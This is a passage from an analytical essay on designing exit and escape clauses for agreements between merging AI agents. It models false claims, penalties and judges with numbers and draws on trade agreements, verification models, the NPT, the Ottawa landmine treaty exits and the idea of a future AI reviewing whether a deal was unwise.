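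Some exit conditions are easy to check. A program could confirm that the merged agent still runs the code the members inspected, or that A received its share of computing time. But somebody has to judge whether the agent has weighed B's interests fairly. A member that judges for itself can leave almost whenever it wants. Its partners have a reason to reject even valid claims, since they lose when it leaves, and the merged agent would be judging its own conduct. An outside judge has none of these conflicts of interest, but it can make mistakes.

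A member might also cause the event that permits exit. Suppose members may leave if the merged agent's income falls below a certain level. If A would gain 20 by leaving and lose only 10 by sabotaging the agent's work, the clause would not keep A in. Such a clause can hold a member only if every way of causing or faking the event would lose the member more than it would gain by leaving.

### False claims and strict judges

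Let s be the probability that the judge accepts a false claim, G what the member gains if it does, and K what a failed claim costs. A false claim does not pay if

sG ≤ (1 − s)K.

If an attempt has a 0.2 chance of success and would gain the member 20, a loss of 5 for each failed attempt removes the temptation. A member that kept trying would fail four times on average before it succeeded, so it would lose 20 to gain 20. For the member that could gain 270 by seizing shared hardware, the loss for each failed attempt must be 67.5.

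These amounts are a quarter of the exit penalties that would deter the same members. They are also easier to collect, because a member whose claim fails is still in the merger, and the merged agent can deduct the amount from its share. But a member with more to gain will put more effort into its evidence. If the member with 270 at stake could raise its chance of success to 50%, the penalty for a failed claim would have to be the full 270 to deter it.

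The judge can also reject a valid claim. Suppose the merged agent has broken its terms, and A would gain 35 by leaving. The table shows how A would fare under four invented judges, each with a penalty for failed claims just high enough to deter the member with 270 to gain.

| Judge | False claims accepted | Valid claims accepted | Cost of a failed claim | A's average gain from claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
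| Lenient | 20% | 90% | 67.5 | 24.8 |
| Strict | 5% | 50% | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| Very strict | 1% | 20% | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Accurate | 5% | 90% | 14.2 | 30.1 |

A stricter judge allows a lower charge, but it traps more members that have good cause to leave. The lenient judge can trap them too, because it requires a high charge. With 67.5 at risk, A would not make a claim unless it had at least a 66% chance of proving the breach. Better evidence helps in both respects, so members have reason to build the merged agent with records that it cannot alter.

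### Paying to escape

Members could also do without a judge and charge everyone who uses the clause, whatever their reason. Most trade agreements contain escape clauses, which let a country suspend its obligations without breaking the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two identical countries that decide in each period whether to keep their trade barriers low. Each gains by raising its own barriers, and this gain varies unpredictably with political pressure at home. Each country knows how much pressure it faces now, but not how much the other faces or what either will face later.

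Without an escape clause, the threat of ending cooperation for good has to deter members from giving in to even the largest temptation. In the earlier merger example, each member earned 130 per period by cooperating and 95 after a break-up, and a temptation of 20 required a discount factor of at least 0.36. If a rare emergency raised the temptation to 150, the required discount factor would be 150/185, or 0.81. Members with a discount factor of 0.75 would cooperate in ordinary times, but the first emergency would end the merger.

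An escape clause lets a member in an emergency pay a fixed cost, defect for one period and then return. The other member does not retaliate, because it may one day need the clause too. In this example, future cooperation is worth about 105 to each member. If using the clause costs less than 20, members will use it in every period. If it costs more than about 105, a member in an emergency will leave for good instead. At any cost in between, members cooperate in ordinary times and return after an emergency.

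Rosendorff and Milner's main result is that some agreement with an escape clause is at least as good for both countries as one without, and that the countries will choose a moderate cost for using it. A country pays voluntarily because paying preserves its place in the agreement, so an international body only has to confirm that it has paid. The model does not determine what unequal countries would agree on. A country that can withstand more political pressure would want a higher cost, and the same disagreement could arise between unequal members of a merger.

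Countries' use of trade rules fits the prediction that escapes with lighter penalties are used more often. Under the main escape clause of GATT, the postwar trade agreement, a country that raised barriers had to compensate exporters or face retaliation. Countries used this clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which carried lighter penalties, more than 2,000 times after 1970. However, the escape clause also required the strongest proof of harm, so penalties may not explain the whole difference. Negotiators later made the clause more attractive by barring retaliation for the first three years of each use.

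Escape clauses may also make agreements easier to reach. Rosendorff and Milner cite Fearon's argument that parties bargain harder over terms that will last a long time, which can delay a deal. An escape clause makes the initial division less final. This could matter a great deal for a merger meant to last indefinitely.

All of this depends on the member wanting to come back. A member that withdrew its computing time during a temporary shortage might well return it and pay the charge, but the winner in the agreement to share 10,000 units would do neither.

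### Proving the need

Members have to pay to check a partner's reasons. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, asked how to combine checks with ordinary limits. Their model has a principal, such as a company's headquarters, and a better-informed agent, such as a division manager who always wants to spend somewhat more than is best for the company. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The manager can spend freely up to a limit and exceed it only by proving the need.

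By analogy, suppose a member sometimes needs to withdraw computing time from a merger. Its need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 units, but it always wants 2 more than it needs, and the harm from a wrong amount grows with the square of the error. If no one checks its need, the best limit on withdrawals is 8 units. A member that needs less than 6 then takes 2 too many, and one that needs between 6 and 10 takes 8, which is the average need in that range.

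Now suppose a member that proves it needs more than 9 units can withdraw exactly what it needs. The best limit for everyone else falls to 7, because it no longer has to allow for the neediest members. The checks therefore help those members and also restrain the others.

The working-paper version, *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), shows that checking everyone is never best, however low the cost. It also describes an exception to the threshold rule. When checks are moderately expensive, it can be better to check only middling requests and approve the largest unchecked. This works if the unchecked amount is so large that someone with a middling need would not want it. It fails if the agent always wants more, as a member tempted to strip a merger of its assets probably would. In that case, the threshold with an escape clause is best whenever checking is worthwhile.

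The exception also requires a principal that sticks to its rule after a check, even when both sides would then prefer something else. Headquarters might give in, and if it cannot hold to its rule, the threshold with an escape clause is again the best rule that uses checks. A merged agent with a fixed program might be better at sticking to its rule, which would give its members more rules to choose from.

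Halac and Yared assume that checks are perfectly accurate and that the two sides cannot pay each other. False claims therefore never succeed, and the charge for failed claims described above is unnecessary. They expect similar results if checks are fairly accurate, but a very unreliable check would mostly waste money. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, Beshkar and Bond (2017) find the same structure in world trade rules, which let governments set tariffs freely below an agreed cap but require them to prove special circumstances to exceed it.

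The wording of the contingency affects how much must be proved. Until 2010, Germany's limit on government borrowing allowed exceptions for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later version allows them for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control that seriously affect its finances. Parliament must approve each exception along with a plan to pay off the extra debt. A merger agreement could likewise require that the event be outside the member's control, which would rule out the sabotage described earlier.

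### Two treaties on weapons

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice and describe the events, but nobody else has to agree that they justify leaving.

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing military exercises by the United States and South Korea and demands from international inspectors. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving and argued that it owed only one more day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other members have never formally settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and this uncertainty has not restrained North Korea.

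Article X therefore works much like a right to leave with three months' notice, although having to give reasons in public may discourage some governments. Nearly every other member has stayed, but most have shown little interest in building nuclear weapons, so their staying is weak evidence that the clause keeps them in.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines uses a contingency in the opposite way, to block exit. Under Article 20, a state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice expires, it stays bound until the conflict ends. War is much easier to observe than a threat to supreme interests, and it is also when a state is most tempted to use mines.

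After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five nearby countries left the Ottawa landmine treaty while they were still at peace. The treaty had 166 members before they left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, according to MAG, a mine-clearing charity. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 (Ukrinform, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*, 2026), and Poland on 20 February (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

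A rule that blocks exit in an emergency gives members a reason to leave as soon as they fear one. It can also let an enemy block a member's exit by causing the emergency. If Russia, which never joined the treaty and so was not bound by the ban, had attacked one of the five during its six months' notice, that country would have remained bound. The rule may not have hastened these exits, though, because the five would probably have wanted mines in place before a war anyway.

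Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention because it was already at war. The United Nations (2025) circulated a one-sentence notice in which Ukraine suspended the treaty from 17 July 2025. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines gave Russia an unfair advantage that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined (quoted in Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). The treaty has no clause allowing suspension, and its members rejected Ukraine's move at their meeting in December 2025. Rosendorff and Milner had noticed that arms control treaties often lack temporary escapes, and suggested that sudden domestic pressure to break such treaties was less common than in trade.

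Ukraine relied on general treaty law, which sometimes excuses a state after a fundamental change of circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) that this excuse does not apply in armed conflict. The international lawyer Robert Kolb writes in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) that the war could arguably qualify, but that no international tribunal has accepted such a plea since the modern rules came into force. He thinks Ukraine remains bound for now because it cannot suspend the treaty immediately on its own. As of December 2026, Ukraine still regarded the treaty as suspended.

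This is the strict judge's error on a large scale. Ukraine had a serious reason to leave the treaty but no lawful way to do so, and it acted as though it had left. Kolb worries that other states may avoid similar treaties for fear of being unable to leave. A full merger could be even harder to escape, because the merged agent would hold the member's assets, whereas Ukraine needs nothing from the treaty to lay mines.

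### Letting a future AI void the deal

Members cannot name events that they fail to imagine. Forethought suggests a broader clause that voids a deal if a chosen future AI model finds that the deal was ill-conceived when the parties made it. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress, by mistake or on grossly unfair terms, but not for poor judgement alone. Forethought thinks a wider test may become workable if rapid progress brings a better understanding of what makes a deal unwise, and if AI helps judges to apply it. It regards a voluntary clause as an easy improvement, but people reckless enough to make a terrible deal might also leave out the clause, so it suggests that the clause could be mandatory for some deals.

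The parties first have to choose the judge. Forethought discusses this choice in a related case where two people bet on a moral question and let an AI settle it. The bettors could use a model from a developer they both trust, agree in advance on the date and the wording of the question, and require the model to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigour. Forethought accepts that they would have to bargain over the model and the prompt.

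A merger makes it harder to choose a judge. The members trust the merged agent because they inspected it, but they cannot inspect a judge that does not exist yet. A future model could also come from a developer that one of the principals owns or influences. If the members instead store a copy of an existing model, they can test it thoroughly, but it will lack the later understanding that the clause is meant to use.

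Requiring two models from different developers to agree would reduce this risk. If each independently accepted 20% of false claims and 90% of valid ones, both would accept 4% of false claims and 81% of valid ones. The cost needed to deter the member with 270 to gain would fall from 67.5 to about 11. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

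The judge must then separate an original mistake from later regret. In the agreement to share 10,000 units, the winner could claim that it had badly underestimated its chances. If a careful reading of the evidence at the time would have given it a 99% chance, an even split was a mistake, because it should have accepted no less than 9,120 units. If the evidence pointed to even odds, the deal was good when it was made and the winner only regrets it now. Either way, the winner would gain 5,000 units by having the deal voided. If a false claim had a 20% chance of fooling the judge, deterring it would take a penalty of at least 1,250 units for failed claims, and somebody would have to collect that from the winner, which is by then the dominant power.

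An AI judge may have an advantage here because the parties could give it only the evidence available when they signed, while a human judge who had lived through the events could not forget who won. A model trained after the events would probably also know the result, which is another reason to store an older one. The parties could also hold the review while the odds were still close to even, when neither would know whether voiding the deal would help it, but they would then have less time to discover a mistake.

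Outsiders need to know how likely the judge is to void the merger. In the dispute over 100 units, C gets 40 by accepting AB's demand. Suppose C holds firm instead, and the judge voids the merger with probability v before the two sides fight. C would get 60 if the judge voided the merger and 30 from a fight if not, an average of 30 + 30v. C therefore accepts the demand as long as v is below one third. A small chance of release does not destroy AB's commitment, provided the members cannot raise that chance when it suits them.

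Once C held firm, A and B would together gain 10 by dissolving AB, so both would certainly tell the judge that the merger had been a mistake. C would support them, and nobody involved would have a reason to defend the merger. If the judge accepted 80% of such unopposed claims, deterring A and B would require a penalty of 40 for a failed claim, payable to somebody who would not waive it. The judge would need its own access to the original evidence, or an advocate whose job was to argue for the merger.

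A promise not to attack C is easier to protect, because C could ask for a hearing. The clause could also let the judge release A and B from their obligations to each other while keeping both of them, and any agent they later built, bound by what AB had promised C. Voiding the merger would then correct a bad bargain between its members without freeing them to attack C.
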